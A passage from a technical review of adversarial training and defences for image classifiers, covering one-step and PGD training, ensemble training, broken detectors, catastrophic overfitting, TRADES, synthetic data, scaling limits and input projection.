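Fixing the leak did not make the ImageNet network robust. The version trained on attacks that take a single step towards the least likely class classified 73.9% of images correctly under that same attack at a budget of 16, compared with 29.5% for an undefended network. When the attacker took many small steps towards the least likely class instead, accuracy was 1.5% with the defence and 0.7% without it. At a budget of 2, those figures were 29.1% and 23.3%. Under an iterative version of FGSM with a budget of 16, the trained network did slightly worse than the undefended one, with 23.2% accuracy compared with 25.9%.

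Kurakin and colleagues reported this failure but saw some protection against black-box attackers. They found that 47–59% of successful FGSM examples transferred between their ImageNet networks, compared with only 9–15% of successful examples from the iterative least-likely-class attack. An attacker without access to the model would therefore do best with one-step examples, which the adversarially trained network seemed to resist.

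### The degenerate minimum

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that this reasoning was wrong because the network's resistance to one-step attacks was itself misleading. Write $x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}$ for the image that FGSM produces. One-step training tries to make $L(\theta, x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}, y)$ small, and a flexible enough network can do this in two ways. It can become robust, so that no change within the budget causes a high loss:

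$$L(\theta, x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}, y) \approx \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx 0 .$$

Or it can make FGSM a bad guide to the worst change:

$$L(\theta, x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}, y) \ll \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) .$$

Tramèr and colleagues call the second outcome a degenerate global minimum. The training loss is as low as it would be for a robust network, but some changes within the budget still cause errors.

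A linear classifier with two classes can't learn to resist FGSM alone, because FGSM is the best possible attack on it. Training can limit the damage only by making the weights smaller or the correct class's lead larger, and both help against every attack within the budget. But in a neural network, the slope of the loss changes from point to point, so training can alter the slope at the original image with little effect on the loss farther away.

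The one-dimensional example from the previous section shows how small a change to the loss is enough to mislead FGSM. Suppose the loss starts as $d^3 + 0.1d$. The slope at $d=0$ is positive, so FGSM moves to $d=1$, where the loss is 1.1. If training changes the loss to $d^3 - 0.1d$, the slope at $d=0$ becomes negative and FGSM moves to $d=-1$, where the loss is −0.9. The loss measured during training has fallen by 2.0, but the highest loss within the budget has fallen only from 1.1 to 0.9, and the label still flips at $d=1$.

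Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern in Kurakin and colleagues' network. On an undefended Inception v3, the one-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached, compared with 7% on the adversarially trained version. The two attacks' changes to the images were also less similar on the trained version, with an average cosine similarity of 0.02 instead of 0.13 (1 would mean the same direction). The loss had become sharply curved around the original images. It hadn't become flat, since the average gradient was larger in the trained network than in the undefended one.

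If the misleading curvature is confined to a small region, an attacker can step out of it before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues' attack, R+FGSM, spends part of the budget on a random change and the rest on one gradient step:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(r), \qquad x_{\mathrm{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta,x',y)\big),$$

where $r$ is random noise and $\alpha$ is now the size of the random step. In the one-dimensional example with $\alpha = 0.5$, the attack starts at either −0.5 or 0.5. The slope is positive at both points, so it ends at 0 or 1, and succeeds half the time where FGSM always fails.

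On ImageNet they used the least-likely-class version of this attack, which could change each pixel by up to 16 levels, with the random step taking up half of that limit. The adversarially trained network's error rate was 64.8% under this attack, compared with 26.6% under the ordinary one-step attack. Two gradient steps without the random change raised it only to 58.3%, so the gradient at the original image was less useful to the attacker than a random direction.

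Black-box attacks also fooled the trained network more often than the ordinary white-box attack did. One-step examples built on three undefended networks gave it error rates of 35–36%, compared with 26.6% for the white-box attack. Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST figures showed the same pattern, but with a smaller gap. Examples built on the trained network were also weaker against other models. They gave an undefended Inception v4 an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for examples built on an undefended Inception v3. Training had therefore made the attack produce weaker examples, because if the network had only learned to recognise one-step examples, those built on it should still have fooled other networks as often as before.

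The obvious fix is to train on R+FGSM examples, which Tramèr and colleagues tried on MNIST. The resulting network classified more than 90% of R+FGSM examples correctly, but its accuracy against 20-step PGD was 18.0%.

### Ensemble adversarial training

The degenerate minimum exists because the network under training also determines how good its own adversarial examples are. Tramèr and colleagues therefore took some of the examples from other networks. In ensemble adversarial training, the developer first trains a few ordinary networks and freezes them. For each batch, the developer then generates adversarial examples from either the network under training or one of the frozen ones. Because adversarial examples often transfer between networks, those from the frozen networks are reasonably harmful to the new one, and its training has no effect on how they are generated.

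Tramèr and colleagues tested the method with 20 attacks transferred from networks not used in training. For Inception v3, the highest error rate under any attack was about 34%, down from 40.8% with ordinary one-step training. For the larger Inception ResNet v2, it fell from 34.5% to 27.0%, not far above its 20.2% error rate on unaltered images. The larger network also came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 defence competition, with an average accuracy of 95.3% against the other competitors' attacks.

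Removing most of the misleading curvature also made the gradients more useful for finding attacks. The one-step attack now reached 13–18% of the loss found by an iterative attack on the Inception v3 models, up from 7%, and two gradient steps once again beat one random step plus one gradient step. But the networks were still not robust to white-box attackers. Their error rates under iterative attacks and under the attack with a random step were about the same as with ordinary one-step training.

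Tramèr and colleagues aimed only at black-box robustness, and even there the protection depended on the attacks of the time. They proved a bound on the error rate under a future black-box attack, but the bound is useful only if that attack isn't much stronger than those used in training. Later attacks were much stronger. In a note added to the paper in 2020, they report that the best one reduced their most robust network to 22% accuracy. They also write that multi-step adversarial training, which others had by then scaled up to ImageNet, had superseded their method.

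The competition's scoring hid this kind of risk because it averaged over attacks. The eventual winner scored 95.3%, but its accuracy was as low as 11.8% under some attacks.

### Training a detector instead

Adversarial examples can also be used to train a detector, and Carlini and Wagner tested three such schemes from 2017. Grosse and colleagues added an eleventh class, "adversarial", to a classifier for the ten digits. Gong and colleagues trained a separate network to tell adversarial examples from ordinary images. Metzen and colleagues attached a detector to the classifier's inner layers.

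Like one-step adversarial training, these schemes did very well against simple attacks. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt Grosse and colleagues' scheme and confirmed that it caught nearly all FGSM examples on MNIST. They then trained the detectors on Carlini-Wagner examples to give them a better chance. When an attacker unaware of the defence used the same attack, Grosse and colleagues' scheme caught 98.5% of the adversarial examples and correctly labelled half of those it missed. Gong and colleagues' detector caught 98%.

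A white-box attacker beat both defences every time. Carlini and Wagner ran their attack on the eleven-class network from Grosse and colleagues' scheme. The average L2 distance to an adversarial example was 2.26, compared with 2.05 for the undefended network, so the attacker needed about 10% more distortion. A black-box attacker, who trained a substitute on the other half of the data, succeeded 98% of the time with or without the defence, and the average distance rose only from 5.1 to 5.3.

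Gong and colleagues' separate detector took slightly more work, because the attack had to fool two networks at once. Carlini and Wagner combined them into one function with $N+1$ classes. The first $N$ logits are the classifier's own, $Z_F(x)_i$, and the last is

$$G(x)_{N+1} = \big(Z_D(x)+1\big)\cdot \max_i Z_F(x)_i ,$$

where $Z_D(x)$ is the detector's output, positive when it flags the image. If the classifier's highest logit is 10 and the detector outputs 0.2, the extra logit is 12 and the combined function rejects the image. If the detector outputs −0.2, the extra logit is 8 and the classifier's label stands. An attack that makes the combined function output a wrong digit has therefore fooled both networks. It succeeded every time, at an average distance of 2.31.

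On CIFAR-10, the detection rate of Metzen and colleagues' detector fell from 99% to 81% when an attacker unaware of the detector switched to the Carlini-Wagner attack. A white-box attacker defeated it completely. The average distance between the original and altered images rose by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but they still looked the same.

Training on a stronger attack did not stop these detectors from failing, which suggests that the attack's strength was only part of the problem. All three learned from examples built to fool the classifier alone. Once a detector is in place, the attacker builds different examples, meant to fool the detector as well. Wang and colleagues' model failed in a similar way. It handled examples built against its undefended predecessor but failed on examples built against itself.

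### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter revived one-step training in 2020. They found that an attack much like R+FGSM could train networks about as robust to white-box attacks as multi-step training does, provided that the developer tuned the step sizes and stopped training early. Tramèr and colleagues, whose own attempt on MNIST had failed, called the result surprising. One-step training is attractive because it takes less computation than multi-step training, which runs a multi-step attack for every batch.

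Stopping early matters because one-step training can fail suddenly. *SORA* (2026), a paper on a new one-step method, describes catastrophic overfitting, a failure in which accuracy under PGD drops to zero within a few epochs (passes through the training data) while accuracy under FGSM rises rapidly. Someone who monitors only FGSM would think training was going unusually well.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded such a collapse. Pan trained a CIFAR-10 network on plain FGSM with a budget of 8/255, and its accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. In a second run with more frequent measurements, this accuracy fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. Over the same 100 batches, the cosine similarity between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell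 from 0.82 to 0.00. The training attack had become harmless, so the network was in effect training on clean images, which is the degenerate minimum again. Accuracy under three-step PGD was 86%, so even that attack did not reveal the collapse.

#### What causes the collapse?

Some recent explanations concern what the network learns. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network responds to a trigger pattern instead of the image's content. On this account, the one-step change is the trigger. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, similarly describes "pseudo-robust shortcuts" that let a network bypass real robustness. Both explanations resemble label leaking, in which the network also exploits the pattern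 the attack leaves.

To find which images set off the collapse, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, sorted each batch into four groups by the network's confidence in its predictions and doubled the budget to 16/255 for one group at a time. Training tolerated larger changes to high-confidence images, but larger changes to low-confidence images, most of which the network already misclassified, were much more likely to set off a collapse. This fits Pan's results, in which the first images to lose their robustness were those where the correct class had the smallest lead. Images lost their robustness in a similar order in a second, independently trained network.

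Pan's own explanation is that the parameters drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so training doesn't push them back. He compared the network's parameters with their running average, which changes slowly because each batch contributes only 0.05% to it. The average stayed robust throughout the collapse. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged parameters to the current ones, recomputing the training attack at each point. After the collapse, accuracy under PGD fell by 69–77% of its value along this line, but the training loss never varied by more than 7.5%. The loss was no lower at the current parameters, so the network had not found a better solution to the training objective.

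The flat path is well measured, but the drift explanation is less complete for plain FGSM training. Random drift should largely cancel out in a running average, yet Pan acknowledges that with plain FGSM the average eventually follows the parameters, which he attributes to a persistent bias in the drift. Something in plain FGSM must therefore push training steadily towards collapse, and the degenerate minimum is a plausible cause.

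#### How well do the remedies work?

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than 20 fast training methods using the same network, training schedule and data. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, averaged over three runs, with the standard deviation of the AutoAttack figure.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
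| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% ± 0.3 | 33 min |
| FGSM with a random start | 77.7% | 43.1% ± 5.3 | 32 min |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% ± 0.4 | 32 min |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% ± 0.2 | 43 min |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% ± 0.1 | 116 min |
| PGD with averaged parameters | 82.4% | 50.5% ± 0.2 | 117 min |

N-FGSM starts from random noise that may exceed the budget, and LIET removes label information during training, but both are still one-step methods. The figure for plain FGSM is well above zero because Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that did best against PGD on held-out images, which will usually predate a collapse. The random start helps on average but is unreliable, as its large standard deviation shows.

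The best one-step methods come within about half a point of PGD training with averaged parameters, in less than half the training time. Comparing them with PGD without averaging would make them look better than they are, because the fast methods commonly used averaging too. GradAlign, which penalises differences between gradients at neighbouring points, reached 48.0% but took 94 minutes, so it lost most of the speed advantage.

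To address this, Zhao and colleagues give each image its own budget, from 4/255 for low-confidence images to 12/255 for high-confidence ones, and adjust the training labels for images the network gets wrong. Their network kept 59.3% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD. In the same experiments, an earlier method called GAT scored 53.0% under 50-step PGD and 47.7% under AutoAttack, so the 59.3% isn't comparable with the AutoAttack figures above.

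Pan's remedy uses the running average of the model's parameters. After each epoch, the training program measures accuracy under PGD on held-out images. If accuracy has fallen more than 8 points below its best value, the program replaces the parameters with their running average. Pan added this rule to a strong one-step method that had collapsed in two of four runs. With the rule, the method averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack over four runs, about the same as the 50.49% for PGD training with averaged parameters, and took about half the time.

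The rule intervened in only one of those four runs, and Pan calculates that four successes are consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%. Repeating one run with a different threshold gives better evidence. The two runs were identical for the first 18 epochs. With a threshold of 8 points, the network finished at 50.61%. A threshold of 10 points triggered the reset one epoch later, when the average was already contaminated, and the network finished at 7.94%. The rule also did not work for plain FGSM training, where the average does not stay robust.

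All these methods rely on a short PGD attack to choose which version of the network to keep, and that check can fail too. Pan describes one collapsed run in which accuracy under PGD stayed high on the held-out images although the network was no longer robust on the test set. Pan and Yao's results for another method, ELLE, suggest the same problem. Its accuracy averaged 47.2% under 50 steps of PGD but only 32.5% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25 points. Those figures would fit two runs that did not collapse, with about 47% accuracy under AutoAttack, and a third with about 3%, whose accuracy under PGD would still have been about 37%.

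## How much robustness does training on PGD attacks give?

Training on one-step attacks can fail because the network may learn to make those attacks ineffective without becoming robust. Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD, which is much harder to make ineffective in this way. Newer attacks have barely reduced the resulting robustness, but it is partial. One of the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks still loses about 21 points of accuracy to attacks with a budget of 8/255, and such networks are much weaker against changes outside the budget used in training.

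### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues looked for parameters that make the average worst-case loss small:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over labelled images. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the usual training problem.

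If the cross-entropy loss on an image stays below 0.69 under every allowed change, the correct class always has a probability above one half, which guarantees that no attack within the budget can change the predicted label. But nobody can compute the worst-case loss exactly for a large network, so PGD training approximates it by running an attack.

For each batch of images, the training program:

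1. adds a random change within the budget to each image;
2. runs $K$ steps of PGD, keeping the parameters fixed;
3. computes the gradient of the loss on the altered images, with their correct labels, with respect to the parameters;
4. updates the parameters to lower that loss.

Mądry and colleagues trained only on altered images, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had given unaltered ones half the weight. Mądry's team ran PGD for seven steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST. They saw no benefit in restarting the attack within a batch, because each image gets a new random start the next time it comes up.

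### Why the gradient at the worst point is the right one

The third step treats the change $\delta$ as fixed, although the worst change depends on the parameters. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this shortcut. If the loss is smooth and a single change $\delta^*$ reaches the maximum, then

$$\nabla_\theta \max_\delta L(\theta, x+\delta, y) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y).$$

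Adjusting the parameters slightly also shifts $\delta^*$. But the loss is flat around a maximum, so a small shift there has almost no effect on it. (If $\delta^*$ lies on the edge of the allowed region, it can only slide in directions where the loss is flat.)

Suppose the model has one parameter $\theta$, the attacker controls one number $d$ between −1 and 1, and the loss is $\theta d - d^2/2$. The loss is highest at $d=\theta$, where it equals $\theta^2/2$. At $\theta = 0.6$, the slope of this worst-case loss is 0.6. Holding $d$ fixed at 0.6 and differentiating the original loss with respect to $\theta$ also gives 0.6, consistent with the theorem.

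How well this shortcut works depends on the attack. If the attack stops early, at $d=0.3$, the computed slope is 0.3, so training still moves $\theta$ in the right direction but only half as far as it should. If the attack ends at $d=-0.1$, the slope is −0.1, and the update increases the worst-case loss.

Real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions. Common components such as ReLU units put kinks in the loss, and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Ties between maxima are another difficulty, and their experiments found many separate maxima with very similar losses. Suppose two changes to an image tie for the highest loss, and the gradients of their losses with respect to two parameters are (1, 1) and (1, −2). A step against the first gradient lowers the first loss but raises the second, whereas lowering only the first parameter would reduce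 both.

In practice, the loss on the training attacks fell steadily on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. This did not rule out another degenerate minimum, in which the network had learned to make PGD fail without becoming robust. Later attacks tested for this. The CIFAR-10 network had 45.8% accuracy under Mądry and colleagues' strongest attack in 2017, and RobustBench lists their method at 44.04% under AutoAttack. PGD training also withstood the attacks in a 2018 case study, which defeated most of the defences it examined.

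### What the attack steps cost

Count a forward pass through the network as one unit of computation, the gradient with respect to the pixels as another, and the gradient with respect to the parameters as a third. An ordinary update then takes about three units. An attack step takes two, because it doesn't need the parameters' gradient. Relative to an ordinary update, training with $K$ attack steps costs roughly

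$$\frac{2K+3}{3},$$

which is 5.7 times as much for seven steps and 7.7 times for ten.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that ten-step training takes nine times as much computation as ordinary training. Their loss function, TRADES, also processes the unaltered image, which accounts for the difference. Developers often use fewer steps on ImageNet, where each step takes a lot of computation. The four robust classifiers central to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were trained with three-step PGD, which by this count triples the computation.

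### Why robust networks need to be larger

A robust classifier has to put the whole region around each training image on the correct side of a boundary, whereas an ordinary classifier only has to do this for the image itself. For an L-infinity budget, this region is a box. A straight line that separates a set of points may still cut through the boxes around them, so the robust boundary can be much more complicated.

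Mądry and colleagues tested how network size affects robustness by repeatedly doubling the size of an MNIST network. The smallest network had two filters in its first layer and four in its second. It learned to classify digits under ordinary training, but under PGD training it gave every image the same label. As the networks grew, the loss on adversarial examples fell. Larger networks were also harder to attack with examples transferred from other models.

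PGD training reduced accuracy on unaltered images even for the large CIFAR-10 network, which labelled 95.2% of them correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after PGD training. On MNIST the figures were 99.2% and 98.8%.

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the much smaller ResNet-18 with ten-step PGD. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.28%, about the same as the original large network's, so size does not explain everything. They then added two new loss terms and a module that rescales the network's internal signals. Accuracy rose from 49.12% to 58.66% under 20-step PGD but only from 44.28% to 47.28% under AutoAttack, so most of the apparent improvement came from using a weaker test.

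### TRADES and the price in clean accuracy

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a model's robust error into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

Natural error is the share of images the model gets wrong before any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an attacker can push across a decision boundary within the budget. For Mądry and colleagues' network on RobustBench, natural error is 12.9% and boundary error is at least 43.1%.

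Reducing a classifier's natural error can increase its robust error. Zhang and colleagues describe inputs spread evenly along a line, in stripes of width $\varepsilon$ whose correct labels alternate. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no natural errors, but an attacker can move any point into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same label is wrong on half the inputs, but its robust error is also only 50%, because no attack can change its output.

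Their training method, TRADES, puts a separate weight on each part. In the form for more than two classes, which appears in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), it minimises the average of

$$L(\theta,x,y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} D\big(p_\theta(x),\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big).$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the model's list of class probabilities and $D$ is the KL divergence, which measures how much two such lists differ. The first term rewards correct labels on unaltered images. The second penalises any change that an attack causes in the prediction, whatever the correct label is. Setting $\beta=0$ gives ordinary training, while a very large $\beta$ favours a model that gives every image the same probabilities.

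Zhang and colleagues reported about 57% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. RobustBench lists the method at 53.08% under AutoAttack, with 84.92% clean accuracy and a perturbation budget very slightly smaller than 8/255. That robust accuracy is nine points higher than that of Mądry and colleagues' entry, but the loss function may not account for the whole gain. In Pan and Yao's comparison, averaging the parameters alone raised the robust accuracy of PGD training by about six points.

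TRADES also needs careful settings. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review combined with a testing toolkit, cites a finding by Li and colleagues that some combinations of batch size, learning rate and $\beta$ cause gradient masking. A weak attack would then overstate the model's robustness.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) estimated how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy by comparing 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary models of the same or similar architecture. The average drop was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, and 8.5 on ImageNet at 4/255. About half of the matches were only approximate. With exact matches alone, the CIFAR-100 drop falls to 14.0 points and the CIFAR-10 drop barely changes.

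These averages don't show that the trade-off is inherent. The striped example depends on differently labelled inputs lying within $\varepsilon$ of each other, and photographs of trucks and cats are rarely that close. If a shortage of training data causes much of the drop in accuracy, more data should improve both clean and robust accuracy.

### Synthetic training images

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, which is few for adversarial training, so developers now add images generated by diffusion models, which work by gradually removing noise. On RobustBench, the robust accuracy of WideResNet-70-16, a large convolutional network, was 57.14% in 2020 without extra images, 66.10% in 2021 with 100 million synthetic images, and 70.69% in 2023 with 50 million from a better generator. Other details of training also changed between these entries.

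Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, isolated the effect more cleanly by keeping the network and the length of training fixed while varying the share of training images drawn from a pool of 50 million synthetic ones. The network was a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how the patches relate to each other. They measured robust accuracy at 8/255 with 40-step PGD.

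| Synthetic share | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 20% | 91.3% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Clean accuracy rose by 17 points and robust accuracy by almost as much, so a shortage of data had been limiting both on this network. Transformers need more data than convolutional networks, which may gain less. The real training images made little difference once the synthetic ones were available, although the generator had learned from CIFAR-10.

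With plenty of data, changing $\beta$ also made little difference to robustness. Raising it from 2 to 6 lowered the transformer's clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1%, while accuracy under AutoAttack stayed between 70.7% and 71.3%.

### Where results stand

Wu and colleagues' largest network reached 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Much of the gain came from scaling up. After 2,000 epochs, their smaller transformer reached 71.31% and a larger one reached 72.17%. Training the larger one for 10,000 epochs raised its accuracy to 74.97%. The table compares their results with the older ones.

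| Method | Data and budget | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Zhang and colleagues (TRADES) | CIFAR-10, L-infinity about 8/255 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 97.00% | 86.06% |
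| Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 82.45% | 44.07% |

Wu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has a lower natural error than many undefended networks, but its boundary error is still about 21%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the boundary error is 38%.

RobustBench does not list Wu and colleagues' networks. As of April 2026, Bartoldson and colleagues ranked first on its CIFAR-10 leaderboard. *MeanSparse* (2024), in second place, adds an operation to a trained network that blocks small variations in its internal signals. Adding it to Bartoldson and colleagues' network raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack that used BPDA to get a usable gradient through the new operation lowered this to 73.10%, slightly below the original network. RobustBench records a similar fall on CIFAR-100, from 44.78% to 42.25%.

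Habibi and colleagues report 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a newer network that uses no adversarial training. It is built from coupled oscillators, simple units that influence each other's rhythm, and was first trained to predict one altered view of an image from another. Because the network starts from random internal states, they used a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 random draws. They don't treat the result as directly comparable with RobustBench's figures, and the network has lower clean accuracy than the large adversarially trained models. A change in the number of dimensions per oscillator also sharply reduced its robustness.

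Robustness has also improved considerably on ImageNet, where the budget is smaller, at 4/255. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reached 47.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, but lost roughly ten points of clean accuracy. *MeanSparse* gives the record two years later, before its own addition, as 59.56%. The 30 ImageNet models that Bunzel examined averaged 46.69% robust accuracy and 73.12% clean accuracy.

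### Can scaling finish the job?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how much robustness adversarial training on CIFAR-10 would gain from more computation. They used ten-step TRADES to train WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generator settings of very different quality. Altogether, they trained 233 combinations of network and dataset.

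They then fitted formulas to the results. For perfect synthetic images, the main ones reduce to

$$\text{loss} \approx \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ remains. With imperfect images, $E$ is larger.

The fits were useful at scales the researchers could test. They indicated that the previous record-holder, a network with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it had seen. A 79-million-parameter network trained on more images with the same amount of computation beat it by about one point. The 73.71% result came from training with more computation (over $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations) on 300 million distinct synthetic images.

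The formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human-level performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. This extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude and applies to one family of networks and one training method. Wu and colleagues' transformers have since done better than the largest WideResNet. The prediction is good evidence that reaching human-level performance just by scaling up the 2024 method is impractical, but weak evidence for an exact ceiling.

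A ceiling on robustness might exist because attacks change some images enough that people mislabel them too. AutoAttack fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the altered versions of those images, and the people also labelled the originals. On the altered images, the people averaged about 64% accuracy, roughly 25 points lower than on the originals, and GPT-4 scored 44%. If people labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

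An altered image counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid, meaning they no longer showed the object named in their label. In 39% of these, the network and most of the labellers made the same wrong choice. The attack had turned a blurry horse, say, into a reasonable picture of something else.

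The study was small, and the participants were not independent of the research. They also made some mistakes on the original images, so the attack did not cause all of the 10% human error. When the researchers removed the invalid images, the network's accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%. But they had looked for invalid images only among the network's mistakes, so removing them could only improve its score. Even so, the network misclassified about one valid image in five, while people misclassified an estimated 3.5%.

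### Does it protect only against the attacks used in training?

Adversarial training mostly carries over to other attacks whose perturbations are no larger than those used in training, although critics often object that it covers only the attacks it was trained on. Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of one attack, PGD. AutoAttack, which includes quite different attacks, lowered their reported accuracy under attack by less than two percentage points.

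The objection is much stronger outside the budget. Mądry and colleagues' networks did as well or better at budgets below the training budget, but the MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply just above its budget of 0.3. When Lin tested PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks at four budgets, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 46.95% at the smallest to 11.48% at the largest. Some decline is inevitable, since a large enough change can erase the object. *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that under large distortions, such as background changes of 20/255 or more, a PGD-trained model did only slightly better than an undefended one. Training on an attack with separate budgets for the object and the background gave noticeably more protection.

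Changing the norm causes a different problem, because training only on L-infinity attacks leaves out the large changes to a few values that an L2 budget allows. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network still had good accuracy under L2 attacks, even at a distance of 4.5, where the changes could confuse a person. But they measured this with PGD, so the result is only an upper bound on the network's accuracy under the strongest L2 attack.

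Talluri tested leading CIFAR-10 models under several norms and found a gap of 23.5 points between their average and worst-case robustness. The models were weakest under the L1 norm, which limits the sum of all the changes. He also cites MultiRobustBench, a study of 16 models under nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the worst attack for each model, accuracy was below random guessing. That result depends heavily on the allowed attack strength, but it rules out general protection.

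Some attacks change an image in ways that no norm measures well. To test models against such attacks, Kang, Sun and colleagues built a set of ImageNet attacks in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), including artificial fog and snow whose patterns an optimiser adjusts to fool the model. They concluded that existing defences provided little robustness to attacks not seen in training.

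Defenders of adversarial training make two main replies. One is that small-norm robustness is useful even if real attackers ignore norms. RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* cites studies in which it helped with transfer learning, interpretability and some unseen changes. Some benefit against unseen changes is compatible with Kang and colleagues' conclusion, since the benefit can be too small to make the defence adequate.

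The other reply is that developers can add new kinds of attack to the training, sometimes with little extra compute. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) starts with a model that is robust in one norm and trains it for one to three more epochs to cover L1, L2 and L-infinity together. But accuracy under all three remains low. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several specialised networks and chooses among them for each image. If an image counts as correct only when the model resists attacks in all three norms, its accuracy is 18.23% on CIFAR-100, up from 15.86% for the better of two earlier methods, and 39.65% on a 100-class version of ImageNet.

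## Why should projecting inputs to fewer dimensions help?

Unlike adversarial training, input projection is meant to remove the attacker's change before it reaches the network. It is based on the claim that natural images fill only a small part of the space of possible images, while an attacker can use all of it.

### The manifold argument

If you choose all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image at random, you will almost certainly get coloured static. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours and edges continue for many pixels, so most of the numbers are fairly predictable from the rest. Researchers therefore describe natural images as lying near a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images.

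The simplest manifold is a flat one. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) measured how many directions a flat manifold needs to capture most of the variance in two standard datasets. On CIFAR-10, 98 directions capture 90% of the variance and 216 capture 95%. On MNIST, where each image has 784 pixels, the figures are 86 and 153.

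Suppose an attacker's change is spread evenly over all 3,072 directions and the defender keeps only the 98 along which the images vary most. The projection then keeps 90% of the variance in the images but only about 3% of the change's squared length, or 18% of its length. It therefore removes most of the attack but only a little of the information available to the classifier.

This calculation assumes that attackers rely on directions in which natural images don't vary. Melamed and colleagues give a theoretical reason why networks should be vulnerable in those directions. They study a network with one hidden layer, trained on data that lie exactly in a flat subspace. Each training step moves a hidden neuron's weights along a combination of the training images, so the step also lies in the subspace. The part of the weights that points out of the subspace therefore keeps its random starting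 value during training. It doesn't affect the network's output on the training images, but an attacker can exploit it.

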